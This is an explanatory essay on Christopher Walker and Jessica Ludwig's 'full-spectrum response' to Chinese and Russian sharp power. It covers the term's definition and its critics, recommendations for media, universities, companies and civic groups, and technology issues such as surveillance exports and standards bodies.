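# Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig's "full-spectrum response" to sharp power

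## What is sharp power, and why did Walker and Ludwig think it needed a new response?

Sharp power is influence abroad that limits free expression, compromises independent institutions and distorts politics, instead of attracting or persuading people. Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig, two researchers at the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) in Washington, introduced the term in December 2017, mainly to describe what the governments of China and Russia do inside democracies. In *A Full-Spectrum Response to Sharp Power* (2021), Walker and Ludwig argued that governments cannot defend against sharp power on their own, and that media, universities, publishers, companies and civic groups have to share the work.

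NED, founded in 1983, is a nonprofit foundation that makes more than 2,000 grants a year to nongovernmental groups abroad. It is legally private, but most of its money comes from the US Congress, according to Democratic Erosion (2019), a website on democratic decline. The funding matters because some critics see "sharp power" as one side's label for the other side's conduct. The International Forum for Democratic Studies is NED's research section and publishes the *Journal of Democracy*. Ludwig was a senior program officer there when the 2021 report came out. Walker, then NED's vice-president for studies and analysis, left in 2025 and is now a vice-president at the Center for European Policy Analysis.

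### Hard, soft and sharp

Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined "soft power" in 1990, uses the example of a wallet to explain the older terms, hard and soft power. Someone who demands your wallet at gunpoint is using hard power, which works by coercion or payment, and what you think doesn't matter. Someone who talks you into handing it over is using soft power, which works by attraction and persuasion. In *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, Nye adds that soft power can serve evil ends. Osama bin Laden neither paid nor threatened the September 11 hijackers, but attracted them with his ideas.

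By 2017 China had spent a decade and tens of billions of dollars on broadcasters, exchanges and Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centres that the Chinese state sponsors on foreign campuses. Russia had built up the television network RT. In the National Endowment for Democracy's *Sharp Power* (2017), Walker and Ludwig argued that many commentators were wrong to treat these efforts as soft power. Judged that way, the efforts had failed and were no cause for concern, because neither country had become better liked in the democracies. In their view, Beijing mostly wanted to silence criticism of itself abroad, Moscow wanted to make democracy look worse, and neither needed to be liked to succeed. They chose the word "sharp" because such influence "pierces, penetrates, or perforates" the information environment of the target country.

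That metaphor left much undefined. In *The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power*, Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig (2020) defined sharp power by its aims, which are to impair free expression, neutralize independent institutions and distort the political environment. Walker and Ludwig keep this wording almost unchanged in their 2021 report, where they warn readers not to equate sharp power with cyberwar or information war. They also include the use of money and access, which can change how a university or a film studio behaves without anyone spreading a false story.

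Walker and Ludwig argued that sharp power works because of a "glaring asymmetry". Russia and China have raised barriers against outside political and cultural influence at home, while taking full advantage of the openness of democracies. For example, Chinese state media can place supplements in Argentine newspapers, but China doesn't give independent foreign outlets similar access.

The 2017 evidence came from think tanks that catalogued Chinese and Russian activity in Argentina, Peru, Poland and Slovakia. In Slovakia, shortly after President Andrej Kiska met the Dalai Lama in 2016, a university's Confucius Institute and the Chinese embassy sponsored an exhibition called "A Chinese Story: Chinese Tibet". In Argentina, the two universities that hosted Confucius Institutes, both public, paid half of the institutes' running costs. But the studies did not measure the effects of this activity,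 and Walker and Ludwig concede that nobody can assess foreign influence apart from domestic politics. Jacek Kucharczyk, who wrote the Polish study, attributed Poland's democratic decline primarily to local causes.

Walker (2018) gives a much clearer example in *What Is "Sharp Power"?* In April 2014, the international arm of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) announced a deal with the Shanghai Media Group that promised it rare access to Chinese audiences. ABC management had agreed to drop news and current affairs that Beijing disliked from its Mandarin service, both in Australia and overseas. Beijing got this concession without threatening force or needing anyone to find China attractive. The ABC's journalists objected, the deal got bad press, and new executives restored the news within a year.

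### From a new word to a plan of defence

Walker and Ludwig first made the case for a response beyond government in *Foreign Affairs* on August 16, 2018, together with Shanthi Kalathil, also of the Forum. Australia was then bringing in laws against foreign interference, which the three welcomed but thought insufficient. They argued that publishers, university administrators and media executives had their own responsibility to resist outside censorship, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's summary of the article, *How Democracies Can Fight Authoritarian Sharp Power*. At that point, "full-spectrum" described the attackers. Democracy Digest's *How democracies can counter authoritarian sharp power* relates the argument that the authoritarians' "full-spectrum approach" called for an equally comprehensive reply.

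The same three authors set four goals for that reply in a January 2020 essay. Institutions should recommit to democratic principles; they should stand together, so that nobody can target them one at a time; democracies should train more people who understand authoritarian states; and they should meet the challenge of technology from those states. The Forum then published eight papers between February 2020 and April 2021, two for each sector covered in the final report. Walker and Ludwig brought the argument to a wider readership in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2021, and the final report followed in June. The National Endowment for Democracy calls the report the "capstone" of the series in *The Long Arm of the Strongman*, its notice of the *Foreign Affairs* article.

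### How ties turn into concessions

Walker and Ludwig's 2021 diagnosis starts with the ordinary partnerships, contracts and funding arrangements that institutions in democracies have built up with counterparts in autocracies since the Cold War. They think the scale of these ties would have been unimaginable two decades earlier. Each tie gives the democratic institution something to lose, so a government that controls the counterpart can change what is in the institution's interest to say or do, usually without issuing an order.

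Edward Lucas (February 2020) and Sarah Cook (February 2021) wrote the two papers on the media, where the weak point is money. A newsroom that has lost advertising cannot keep a reporter who knows China, while Xinhua, China's state news agency, offers free copy. Walker and Ludwig (2021), in *Una respuesta de amplio espectro al poder incisivo*, the Spanish edition of the report, note that a content deal with Italy's main news agency let Xinhua dominate search results for news about China in Italian. They also cite the China Media Project, a research group, which found that some 200 outlets in forty countries republished 750 different paid supplements from the *People's Daily* during the two weeks of China's 2021 National People's Congress, about 4,500 placements in all. The count does not measure how many people read them.

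Universities, think tanks and academic publishers depend on foreign money, students and access. Glenn Tiffert (May 2020) found that some universities in Australia and Germany had signed funding agreements with the Confucius Institute headquarters in Beijing that required them to obey Chinese law and let a Chinese court decide any dispute. A researcher who needs a visa for fieldwork may also drop an awkward topic without being asked. Nadège Rolland (December 2020) added that the term "think tank" can mislead. Western partners tend to assume that a think tank that answers to a ruling party is similar to an independent one, when the two share little but the name.

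In commerce, the key term is corrosive capital, meaning money that comes from authoritarian states or their proxies on opaque terms and weakens the recipient country's institutions. Martin Hála (March 2020) examined how it redirects institutions in democracies, and Ruslan Stefanov and Martin Vladimirov (November 2020) traced Russian money in Latin America. The sums can be modest. Walker and Ludwig stress "elite capture", in which an outside power gives well-connected local people a stake in the relationship, which they then protect. Nicholas Wright (August 2020) and Samantha Hoffman (April 2021) covered technology, where apps built under censorship spread abroad and Chinese firms propose technical standards that other countries may adopt.

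Walker and Ludwig also argue that concessions set precedents. The Spanish edition lists five: the ABC dropped news, universities made agreements that undercut academic freedom, technology firms gave in to Moscow over its territorial claims, entertainment companies restricted material about Saudi rulers, and German officials withdrew a report on Beijing's influence in their country. Each concession may look small and had its reasons, but each also signals whose rules prevail and makes it easier for the next publisher or dean to give way. Expectations shift, and the institutions grow weaker, which invites more pressure. Walker and Ludwig call this a "debilitating cycle" of democratic deterioration and further exploitation.

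Two episodes from academic publishing in 2017, both in Walker's 2018 essay, give this argument mixed support. In August, Cambridge University Press removed roughly 300 articles from a Chinese website for its journal *China Quarterly* after the authorities threatened to make all its journals inaccessible in China. It reversed itself after scholars protested. In October, Springer Nature, a larger publisher, announced that it had blocked hundreds of articles on its own Chinese-language site, again under official pressure. One publisher's recovery did not protect another, which fits Walker and Ludwig's view that institutions need common standards. The episodes fit the idea of a ratchet less well, because Cambridge did recover, as the ABC had. The report collects such episodes, but Walker and Ludwig do not measure whether one concession makes the next more likely, so the cycle remains a plausible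 mechanism with examples for and against it.

### Why neither repair nor a border is enough

By 2021, many people in democracies thought their countries should get their "own house in order" before dealing with outside pressure. Walker and Ludwig agree that democracies need to fix their domestic problems, but argue against waiting to respond, because China and Russia will not "hit a pause button" in the meantime. China and Russia also exploit some of those problems, including underfunded newsrooms, weak transparency rules, and leaders who dismantle checks on their own power.

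External defence alone also fails. Police and regulators can deal with covert or coercive interference, and Walker and Ludwig want them to, but the ABC deal was neither forced on anyone nor secret in its existence. The public broadcaster's managers wanted the contract, and its own staff got it undone. A state could try to ban all such contracts, but it would then be deciding what broadcasters and universities may do with their partners, and Walker had already insisted in 2018 that democracies cannot give up their own standards to keep out someone else's censorship. He and Ludwig therefore call for internal reform and external defence together, with non-government institutions doing much of both.

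### Is "sharp" only a word for what autocracies do?

A columnist at Fair Observer made the harshest version of this complaint, calling sharp power a "convenient neologism" for diverting attention from one's own nation's behaviour. Chinese critics have also complained of a double standard. Democratic Erosion replies that the term refers to the deceptive character of some Chinese activities, not to the fact that China carries them out. That answer works only if the people who use the term would also apply it to a democracy that acted deceptively.

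Nye applies the term to American as well as Chinese actions. He defines sharp power as "the deceptive use of information for hostile purposes" and counts it as a type of hard power, since deception takes away free choice. He distinguishes it from soft power by whether the source is disclosed. Open broadcasting by RT or Xinhua in another country is therefore soft power, however unwelcome the message, while China Radio International's secret backing of foreign stations is sharp power. He also counts as sharp power the secret American funding for anticommunist parties in Italy's 1948 election and the CIA's covert support for the Congress for Cultural Freedom. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, he again classed covert American support for publications and parties as "deceptive sharp power". His main worry, that democracies will overreact, is a separate argument.

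Walker uses a different test to distinguish sharp power from soft power. In April 2026, on the podcast Democracy Paradox (*Christopher Walker Revisits Sharp Power*), host Justin Kempf asked him whether democracies use sharp power too. Walker replied that one should look at "the effects of the engagement" and at how the power is exercised. The same kind of instrument, such as an international broadcaster, can therefore exert either soft or sharp power. In his view, Radio Free Europe, which the US government funds, exerts soft power because it brings more voices to places that do not permit them. He says China's state broadcaster CGTN has a "very bounded editorial space" under a political authority that faces no real checks.

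The test has one clear advantage over Nye's, which is that it can identify harm done openly. The ABC's cuts did harm by taking material off the air, and the harm would have been the same if management had announced them. Nye could reply that trading market access for silence is payment, and therefore hard power, which needs no new name. That may be right, but hard power also includes trade embargoes and military force, so the category is of little help to a broadcaster's board.

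Walker's own examples do not follow the test, though. He judges Radio Free Europe by its mission and CGTN by who controls it, not by their effect on audiences. In a country with a free press, an openly labelled Chinese channel may simply add one more voice, if a poor one, and on Nye's rule it would be soft power. Calling it sharp by its effect would require evidence that it displaced other reporting or led someone to suppress that reporting. That has sometimes happened, possibly with the Italian search results, but it has to be shown in each case. Under a consistent effects test, some actions by democracies would also count as sharp power. The definition is neutral between kinds of government, but Walker and Ludwig do not apply it neutrally. Secret CIA money compromised the independence of the publications that took it, which clearly fits the 2020 definition, yet Walker names no such case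 in the interview. He allows that some people in democracies may be tempted to sideline voices, and calls that "deeply inadvisable". When Kempf brought up British wartime broadcasts meant to manipulate German listeners, Walker talked about future policy and did not classify the broadcasts. In 2018 he had written that a country can wield both soft and sharp power, but his example was China.

Scholars disagree about whether sharp power should be separated from soft power. Bader and Loughlin (2026), in *Soft power beyond liberal democracy*, cite Walker's 2018 essay as an example of the field's habit of treating attraction as something liberal democracies have and authoritarian influence as coercion or manipulation. They find this distinction "increasingly difficult to sustain". Interwar fascism and postwar communism spread partly because people abroad admired them, and many people today value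 the growth and stability of countries like Singapore or Vietnam above liberal participation. They also argue that the line between persuasion and manipulation is blurred, since nearly all persuasion involves some framing, and that researchers would do better to study how audiences receive a message than to judge the sender's morals. Pareishvili, in *From Soft Power to Sharp Power*, defends the distinction. He thinks commentators too often mistake disinformation for soft power, and he wants to keep sharp power as a separate term and extend it to ideas, such as Russia's use of Western scholarship in its messages to Western audiences.

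Bader and Loughlin are right that writers on authoritarian influence tend to assume that what a government sends out has had its intended effect, and readers could easily make the same assumption from the supplement count in the 2021 report. Their own method works poorly for censorship, however, because audiences can only respond to what reaches them. A listener to the ABC's Mandarin service in 2014 could judge the programmes she heard, but not the reports that management had dropped.

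## What are media, universities, companies and civic groups asked to do?

Walker and Ludwig assign responsibility according to how a foreign government exerts influence. Covert or coercive interference, such as a secret payment to an official or a threat against a researcher, may call for police, prosecutors or regulators. For other kinds of influence, they look to the institutions that sign deals with foreign partners, because "government alone cannot craft an effective defense" against so many kinds of influence. On NED's page for the report, they add that authoritarian governments see independent civil society as a weak point, and that democracies should mobilize it as a strength.

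In *China's Global Media Footprint*, Cook (2021) places sharp power in a "gray zone" between ordinary public diplomacy, which democracies also practise, and activity that is covert, corrupt or coercive. An ambassador's signed opinion piece is at the harmless end of this range. A deal for a local paper to run copy from Xinhua is in the middle. Most readers either miss the byline or don't know that the agency answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Such a deal may be legal, so editors must decide whether to sign it.

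Editors and deans still need the state's help with some of these tasks. In *Firming Up Democracy's Soft Underbelly*, Lucas (2020) calls for laws that make media ownership, including any ties to a foreign state, more transparent. A newsroom cannot compel that disclosure, and without it may not know who is making an offer.

### Reading the contract before signing it

Glenn Tiffert, who wrote the series paper on universities, argued that their usual checks on partners were not designed for institutions under authoritarian control. Walker and Ludwig want universities and think tanks to consider how an arrangement could damage their independence and reputation, as well as its financial cost. They are thinking of money linked to the authorities in Baku, Abu Dhabi or Riyadh as well as partnerships in Russia and China.

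The Confucius Institute contracts are the easiest case because they put some of what the universities conceded in writing. If an agreement binds an Australian or German university to Chinese law and requires disputes to go to a Chinese court, anyone who reads the clause can see the problem. Griffith University in Australia signed an agreement with the institutes' Beijing headquarters in 2011 to set up an institute for tourism.

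The location of the office matters too. Walker said on Democracy Paradox in 2026 that the Alliance Française and the Goethe-Institut, the French and German counterparts of the Confucius Institutes, almost always stay outside the universities they work with. The Chinese side insisted on having its institutes inside, which gave it leverage over the host. He also recalled the "Braga incident" at a Portuguese university, where Confucius Institute representatives tore pages about Taiwan out of the programme for a European Association for Chinese Studies event. No one could have predicted that from reading a contract, but a university that had asked who controls events on its campus would have been better placed to object.

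### What a company should refuse

Walker and Ludwig want companies to adopt strategies for resisting pressure from authoritarian governments to revise public statements, punish employees or alter maps. Companies have faced all three demands. Apple and Google, for example, showed Crimea as Russian territory to users inside Russia.

In the best-known case involving an employee, Daryl Morey, then general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, posted a short message supporting the protesters in Hong Kong in October 2019. Chinese sponsors dropped the team, and state media stopped broadcasting National Basketball Association (NBA) games. Walker and colleagues write that NBA players and officials then distanced themselves from Morey, and cite an analysis suggesting that online trolls had attacked him to manipulate the debate about Hong Kong. The NBA's commissioner later said the Chinese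 government had pressed the league to fire him. Morey left the Rockets in late 2020, but Walker and Ludwig do not show that he left because of the pressure.

So people in the league gave in to pressure over what they said, but Morey kept his job for about another year. A written policy might have helped with both. The commissioner could have pointed to it instead of improvising, and Chinese officials would have known in advance that demanding a dismissal was pointless. But it would not have put the games back on the air. Walker and Ludwig argue that giving in also harms a company, because censorship wears down the creativity and authenticity that make people want a brand. They don't estimate the size of that loss, which is much harder for a league to measure than cancelled broadcasts.

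Refusing is easier for an organization with little to lose in China. In 2018, the organizer of a small football tournament in London for minority groups and would-be nations kept the Tibetan team in despite pressure to exclude it.

### Agreeing on an answer in advance

Institutions often respond to this kind of pressure alone and in a hurry. When Beijing sanctioned European scholars and research institutes in 2021, the directors of other European institutes issued a joint statement of solidarity, as did the board of the European Association for Chinese Studies. Walker and Ludwig praise these statements but think they would be much more effective if they came from standing arrangements, with expectations and rules set in advance.

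One early model is a March 2018 statement by the Association of University Presses, which Walker and colleagues cite as an example of a common standard. It reaffirmed the presses' principles in response to government demands for censorship. The statement came seven months after Cambridge University Press had removed *China Quarterly* articles, so it was more useful for later cases than for that one.

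Walker and Ludwig also propose a pact among news publishers to refuse advertorials (paid articles laid out like journalism) from repressive governments. Unlike signing a statement, joining the pact would cost publishers revenue. The *People's Daily* campaign of 2021 had roughly 4,500 placements in twelve languages, an average of more than twenty per outlet. A pact confined to one country would have left most of the campaign running.

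Cook asks only that local media become more aware of the journalistic and political pitfalls of paid supplements, Chinese investment and co-productions, which leaves each editor to decide whether to accept them. Her paper also shows a gap in the pact. Xinhua has signed content-exchange agreements with news services in Australia, Italy, Bangladesh, Nigeria and elsewhere. These supply news copy, not advertising, so an outlet could honour the pact and still fill its China coverage with Xinhua's reports. On the other hand, anyone who accepts Nye's rule that open influence is soft power would object that the pact goes too far, because outlets could run the supplement if they labelled it clearly.

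### Would a pact hold?

In a hypothetical case, which is not from Walker and Ludwig, several publishers face the same censor, and each must comply or refuse. A publisher that refuses alone has a lot to lose, because the censor can punish it and carry on with its rivals. If they all refuse together, each has little to lose because the censor has no other publisher to turn to.

| Cost to one publisher | Rivals comply | Rivals refuse |
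|---|---|---|
| It refuses | 10 | 2 |
| It complies | 4 | 4 |

A publisher that expects its rivals to comply should comply too, because its loss is 4 if it complies and 10 if it refuses. If it expects them to refuse, it should refuse, because its loss is then 2 rather than 4. General compliance and general refusal can therefore both last, although refusal leaves every publisher better off. No publisher gains by breaking a promise to refuse if the others keep theirs, so a pledge can be enough to sustain refusal.

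The publishers have to believe the pledge. If *p* is the probability that the rivals refuse, refusing costs 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average, or 10 − 8*p*, which is below 4 only when *p* is above 75%. A vague declaration of shared values probably won't make a publisher that sure its rivals will refuse.

Suppose instead that a publisher that complies while its rivals refuse gains 1 rather than losing 4, because it picks up the business they turned away. Complying is now better whatever the rivals do, since the publisher gains 1 rather than losing 2 if they refuse, and loses 4 rather than 10 if they comply. Everyone therefore complies and loses 4, when they could all have refused and lost only 2. A pledge to refuse fails on its own because every signatory does better by breaking it. The pact also needs a penalty of more than 3 for complying, so that each publisher would again do better to refuse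 if it trusted the others to refuse too.

Advertorials seem to be the case where a newspaper gains by breaking ranks, since an advertiser that one paper turns away can take its money to a competitor. Solidarity with sanctioned scholars probably fits the original table better, because an institute gains little by being the only one that doesn't sign.

Walker and Ludwig say almost nothing about enforcement. They warn that institutions without solidarity will lose bargaining power and expose themselves to intimidation. This is a good reason to want a pact, but it does not stop a member from breaking it. They name no body to monitor the publishers, no penalty, and no test for which governments count as repressive.

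Lucas comes closest to proposing a mechanism. He suggests a charter of responsible practice, with input from professional associations, unions, journalism schools and industry bodies, and he wants to raise the "social cost" of dealing with state-owned propaganda channels. Disapproval from colleagues can work as a penalty, especially in a small profession, but it is likely to have the least effect on the outlets that most need the money. Lucas doubts that anyone can make money from responsible, high-quality news in a country like Montenegro, with 620,000 people, few advertisers and subsidized competitors. A stricter pact could also conflict with competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to turn away a customer.

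### Finding out who is behind a deal

Ruslan Stefanov and Martin Vladimirov, who studied Russian money in Latin America for the series, describe three common forms of corrosive capital. An authoritarian state may offer loans that resemble development aid, back a large infrastructure project, or invest through companies that are private only in name. In all three, both the negotiations and the terms are kept secret. Walker and Ludwig argue that Beijing and Moscow tend to repeat these patterns from country to country, so researchers and reporters who have analyzed one deal can help others recognize the next. They want the more experienced think tanks to work with promising people in places that have few independent specialists on China or Russia.

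The Czech case shows what a specialist might look for. CEFC China Energy, a Chinese company, set up its European headquarters in the Czech Republic, and soon afterwards President Miloš Zeman made its chairman, Ye Jianming, an honorary adviser. The appointment was not in itself a police matter. The useful question was whom Ye answered to, and investigating that takes someone who knows how Chinese companies relate to the party. Corruption allegations in China later brought down Ye and the company. Zeman continued to promote close ties with Beijing, at times against the policy preferences and security concerns of other parts of the Czech government.

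Bolivia's government agreed with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, to build a nuclear research centre in El Alto. The deal went ahead without the review and legislative approval that Bolivian law required. The government quickly created a new nuclear agency around the agreement, and the builders got permission to start work before anyone had done a feasibility study. Work apparently continued after a new government decided to suspend the project.

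These are also hard cases for a strategy that relies on exposure. Zeman did not change course after CEFC's public collapse, and officials in Bolivia bypassed the existing legal safeguard. Researchers can find and publish the facts, but a court, a legislature or the voters still have to act on them. The work therefore can't be divided cleanly between civic groups and the state, because the state has to act on much of what civic groups uncover.

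### Has any of it worked?

Walker and Ludwig think civic groups in Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic had gone furthest in investigating sharp power and explaining it to the public. They write that such countries had "arguably made the most progress". This is close to circular, because they pick out countries by how much their civic groups investigate and then credit them with progress in roughly the same thing. They give no measure of whether foreign influence fell, and Zeman was still the Czech president when they wrote. The January 2020 essay makes a more modest claim about Australia, that reporting, think-tank analysis and academic research were contributing to a serious public debate.

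A study by Freedom House, a Washington organization that rates political freedom around the world, covered Chinese media influence in 30 countries from 2019 to 2021. Freedom House rated Beijing's efforts as high or very high in 16 of them and found that they had increased in 18, but that democratic pushback had often curbed their impact. In Democracy Paradox's *Sarah Cook on China's Expanding Global Media Influence* (2022), Cook said more than 130 outlets were republishing content from Chinese state media or embassies.

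The examples of resilience in Freedom House's press release partly support Walker and Ludwig. They include newsrooms in Kenya, Peru and the Philippines and training programmes for journalists in Tunisia, South Africa and Nigeria, but also parliaments in Australia, Italy and Kuwait, so governments deserve some of the credit. In many countries, political leaders or media owners were weakening these defences from inside. Schenkkan and Cook, both then at Freedom House, conclude that democracies are resilient when they protect independent journalism and civic groups and have laws that make media ownership and foreign states' activities transparent.

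That is very close to what the 2021 report recommends, but it is not fully independent confirmation, because Cook co-wrote the Freedom House study and had also written one of the eight papers behind Walker and Ludwig's report. The study does suggest that pushback can limit influence that is still growing, which the 2021 report had not established. Walker was gloomier in *Rising to the Sharp Power Challenge* (2022), where he thought that "a handful of democracies" had responded effectively and that most societies were dangerously underequipped.

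The evidence for universities is thinner. On Democracy Paradox, Walker said that some democracies had become better at scaling back their Confucius Institutes or cutting ties altogether. As he understood it, many institutes had moved from northern to southern Europe, and their presence had grown in Latin America and the Balkans. He was giving an impression rather than a count. If it is right, universities in some countries learned to refuse the institutes, and the programme went where fewer people questioned it. One would expect this when institutions refuse country by country, without the shared rules that Walker and Ludwig wanted.

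### Who pays for the civic groups?

The plan depends on civic groups having the staff to do this work. Early in 2025 the US government withheld money that Congress had appropriated for NED. NED suspended grants and sued for the money. Civic groups abroad lost another source of support when the government closed USAID, its foreign aid agency.

Some of the recommendations don't depend on grants. A university can read its own contracts, and a sports league can write a policy on what its staff may say. Building local expertise and tracing deals are much more vulnerable to funding cuts, because they need researchers who are paid to spend months on a single company. The National Endowment for Democracy (NED) gives its grants to groups outside the United States, so a cut to its funding is likely to do the most harm in poorer democracies with few other donors, which also have fewer specialists.

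Walker and Ludwig do not say who should pay for the expertise they call for. Cook asks donors to make sure that groups monitoring Chinese media influence have the resources to continue. Neither paper plans for the loss of a major democratic funder. Yet a group that relies on one government's yearly budget has much the same weakness that Walker and Ludwig found in a newsroom that depends on one advertiser. More private money would spread the risk. The Smith Richardson Foundation, a private donor, helped pay for the series.

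By April 2026 Walker thought the democracies had not been investing "in a meaningful way to compete", while China, Russia and the Gulf states had kept up their spending. He told Democracy Paradox that news organizations had drastically cut their correspondents in Asia and Eurasia over 25 years, partly for lack of money and partly because Beijing and Moscow refused visas, and that public funding for independent information had shrunk over the same period. When Kempf asked whether the closure of USAID meant that America had turned away from soft power, Walker did not discuss the agency, but said the American public would have to understand how investing in non-military influence serves its own security. He also wants governments to enable more private initiatives, but these would need money, and by his own account independent media have less of it.

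## What does the response ask for on AI, surveillance and technology suppliers?

Outside influence can be built into a technology product, where it is harder to notice than a censor's demand to a publisher. A city that buys a camera network may not find out for years who else can watch the footage.

In the January 2020 essay, Walker and colleagues said democracies should deal with the spread of technology from authoritarian countries, where companies face little independent oversight and have strong incentives to cooperate with the state. They also said democracies should hold platforms based in democratic countries to democratic norms, which the platforms do not meet automatically. Google, for example, had been working on a censored search engine for China, and there was an outcry when a whistleblower revealed it. They see that kind of public argument as an advantage democracies have.

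In the 2021 report, Walker and Ludwig also write that democracies "need to stimulate a race to the top" in free expression, reliable information and privacy. A mayor who is blocked from buying bad surveillance cameras still wants cameras, so someone has to offer her better ones.

A race to the top among technology suppliers works only if buyers reward the supplier with the best standards. A city government is likely to compare suppliers on price, loans and promises about crime. The people who would suffer if the police misused the system, such as opposition politicians, have no part in the sale. Huawei reportedly set up a $1.5 billion fund for smart-city projects in Africa, and Walker and Ludwig don't say who would finance an alternative.

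### Who else can use a city's cameras?

Ecuador's ECU 911 is a safe-city system, a package of cameras, software and control rooms for policing and emergencies. Beijing lent the money for it, and Huawei and a Chinese state-owned company built it. Officially it served the police and emergency services, but the *New York Times* found in 2019 that Ecuador's intelligence agency could also see the footage. Walker and colleagues credit local civic groups with informing the international reporting, and they want groups elsewhere to learn from the case.

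The known problem in Ecuador was that its own government had access to the feed. A different supplier would not have solved this, because a company from a democracy could have built a network that sent the same feed to the same agency. In Uganda, by contrast, the supplier's own staff were accused of taking part. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped intelligence agents spy on prominent opposition politicians, which Huawei denied.

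Walker and colleagues warn that when a state-linked Chinese company provides face recognition or translation software abroad, the party-state may be able to obtain the data that passes through it. The company can also use the data to improve its tools. Hoffman (2021), in *Double-Edged Sword*, gives the example of a 2018 agreement between Zimbabwe and CloudWalk, a Chinese firm, for a national face-recognition system. Zimbabwe agreed to send its citizens' biometric data to China, where it would help the software recognize a wider range of faces. Better software would then win CloudWalk more customers, who could supply more data. Hoffman adds in a note that she does not know whether the agreement took effect, so the example shows only what was planned.

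Her case for assuming that Beijing can get the data rests partly on Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. She concludes that Chinese companies have no real power to refuse. Yet she reports that some private companies refused to give local governments their users' location data during the COVID-19 outbreak in early 2020. Refusing a local government is probably much easier than refusing the security services, and a foreign customer could not tell whether a company had given in. It makes sense for a city to plan for possible access without treating it as proven.

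Wright (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms*, wants to limit the damage by keeping different kinds of data apart, whoever supplies the system. He distinguishes "broad data", which people generate constantly on phones and other devices, from "ground truth" data such as tax returns, medical records and police files. The official records act as labels for the broad data, so a government that combines phone locations with police files can train a system to pick out people whose movements resemble those of known dissidents. The authorities in Xinjiang already combine diverse data to monitor Uyghurs.

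Wright thinks it is dangerous to break down such "silos", as the World Bank and many management writers advise. Agencies could still share records case by case, with permission. Keeping records separate also limits what a thief can take. Chinese hackers stole intimate data on about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which had stored it together.

Withholding training data is a weaker barrier than it was in 2020, when AI needed vast amounts of labelled data and was poor at judging context. Today's general-purpose models need far less labelled data for a new task, and a government can buy or download one that somebody else has trained. Data silos still restrict what an official can learn about a particular person, because even an excellent model can't read a medical file it has no access to.

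### When an app brings its political rules along

In September 2019, leaked documents showed that TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, had told its moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square or Tibetan independence. TikTok said it had since replaced these rules with "localised approaches". Until then, TikTok could censor a London user's video under a rule written to suit the Chinese government, and the user would not know the rule existed.

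Walker and Ludwig cite a May 2020 report by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, closely monitored foreign users to adjust its censorship in China. Two friends in Toronto might freely exchange a cartoon banned in China and thereby help the company block it in Shanghai.

Russian firms sell surveillance more openly. SORM, Russia's interception system, gives the authorities copies of all internet traffic. Russian companies sell products with surveillance options modelled on SORM to customers in Latin America, the Middle East and especially the former Soviet states. Warning these customers about hidden risks will do little good if they want to buy surveillance.

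A 2024 US law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to give up control of the app's US business or face a ban. Since January 2026 a joint venture has run that business and made its moderation decisions. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX, each hold 15% of the venture, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%.

This probably makes it harder for Beijing to influence what Americans see. But the public learned of the 2019 rules only through a leak, and new owners can be just as secretive. MGX has close ties to the rulers of Abu Dhabi, and Walker and Ludwig warn universities and think tanks about money linked to the authorities there. By that reasoning, the sale reduced Beijing's leverage but gave another authoritarian government a stake. It also did nothing for TikTok's users outside the United States.

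### What about platforms from democracies?

Wright blames much of the weakness of democratic platforms on a market failure. Advertisers spent about $84 billion on social media in 2019, so companies had a strong incentive to build tools for targeting people. They had no similar incentive to spend money on tools that protect users from manipulation. In July 2018, Facebook alarmed its investors when it warned about the cost of dealing with disinformation and data protection.

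Walker and Ludwig take up Wright's proposal that civic groups and technology companies develop protections together. One early project, Choice Shield, was an app or browser extension that would let people decide how many manipulated images they saw and which organizations judged the images. Two small pilots in 2019 found considerable interest among Facebook users. But Facebook had earlier taken legal steps against a simpler tool of this kind, and Wright expects some Western companies to resist privacy standards because their business depends on personal data. He thinks such standards would suit Apple and Microsoft better, so voluntary cooperation is likely to work best with companies that already depend less on personal data.

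Wright also wants democratic governments to have more authority over technology companies. His tone differs from that of the 2020 essay, in which Walker and colleagues describe "cybersovereignty", the division of the internet along national borders, as an idea that authoritarian governments conceived. Wright argues that democracies should reclaim "digital sovereignty", because only states can tax a foreign platform or hold it to account in court. He would pair it with legal protection against the state, which could otherwise use the same powers to censor.

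### How does one country's proposal become another's default?

Standards bodies agree on technical rules for products. The main ones in this debate are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is a United Nations agency, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their standards are voluntary, and powerful democracies can ignore them, but many poorer countries adopt them because they lack the resources to write their own. Chinese companies had proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and Walker and Ludwig thought many developing countries would probably use them if the ITU approved them.

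One of Wright's examples is an international standard for "smart" street lighting, adopted in June 2019 from a proposal by two Chinese companies, ZTE and China Mobile. The standard includes an option to add video monitoring and reportedly reflects the design of ZTE's own product. A town that follows it can turn its street lights into a camera network, and ZTE has a head start in selling the equipment.

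A standard can also build a policy into software. Hoffman describes a 2015 Chinese standard for facial recognition, which police bodies drafted with research institutes and companies such as Hikvision and Dahua. It has fields for a person's nationality and ethnic identity, so software that follows it has a place to record that someone is Uyghur before police decide to search for Uyghurs.

China's role in the international standards bodies grew fast from a low base. Hoffman reports that the number of ISO committee secretariats held by China rose by 73% between 2011 and 2020. Wright notes that China's share was still under 10% in 2018, and that the European Union, Britain, the United States and Japan held almost all the rest. He thinks China's technical expertise entitles it to a role, and he warns that pushing back too hard could split the system. China was rumoured to be considering an Asian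 standards organization of its own.

### The proposal for a new internet protocol

The most ambitious Chinese proposal, "New IP", failed. It would have redesigned the Internet Protocol, the common rules that let separate networks exchange data. Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on it in September 2019, according to ETNO, the association of European telecom operators. Walker and Ludwig feared it would help governments control access. According to the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, two ITU study groups declined to take it on in December 2020 and agreed to stop discussing it until at least March 2022.

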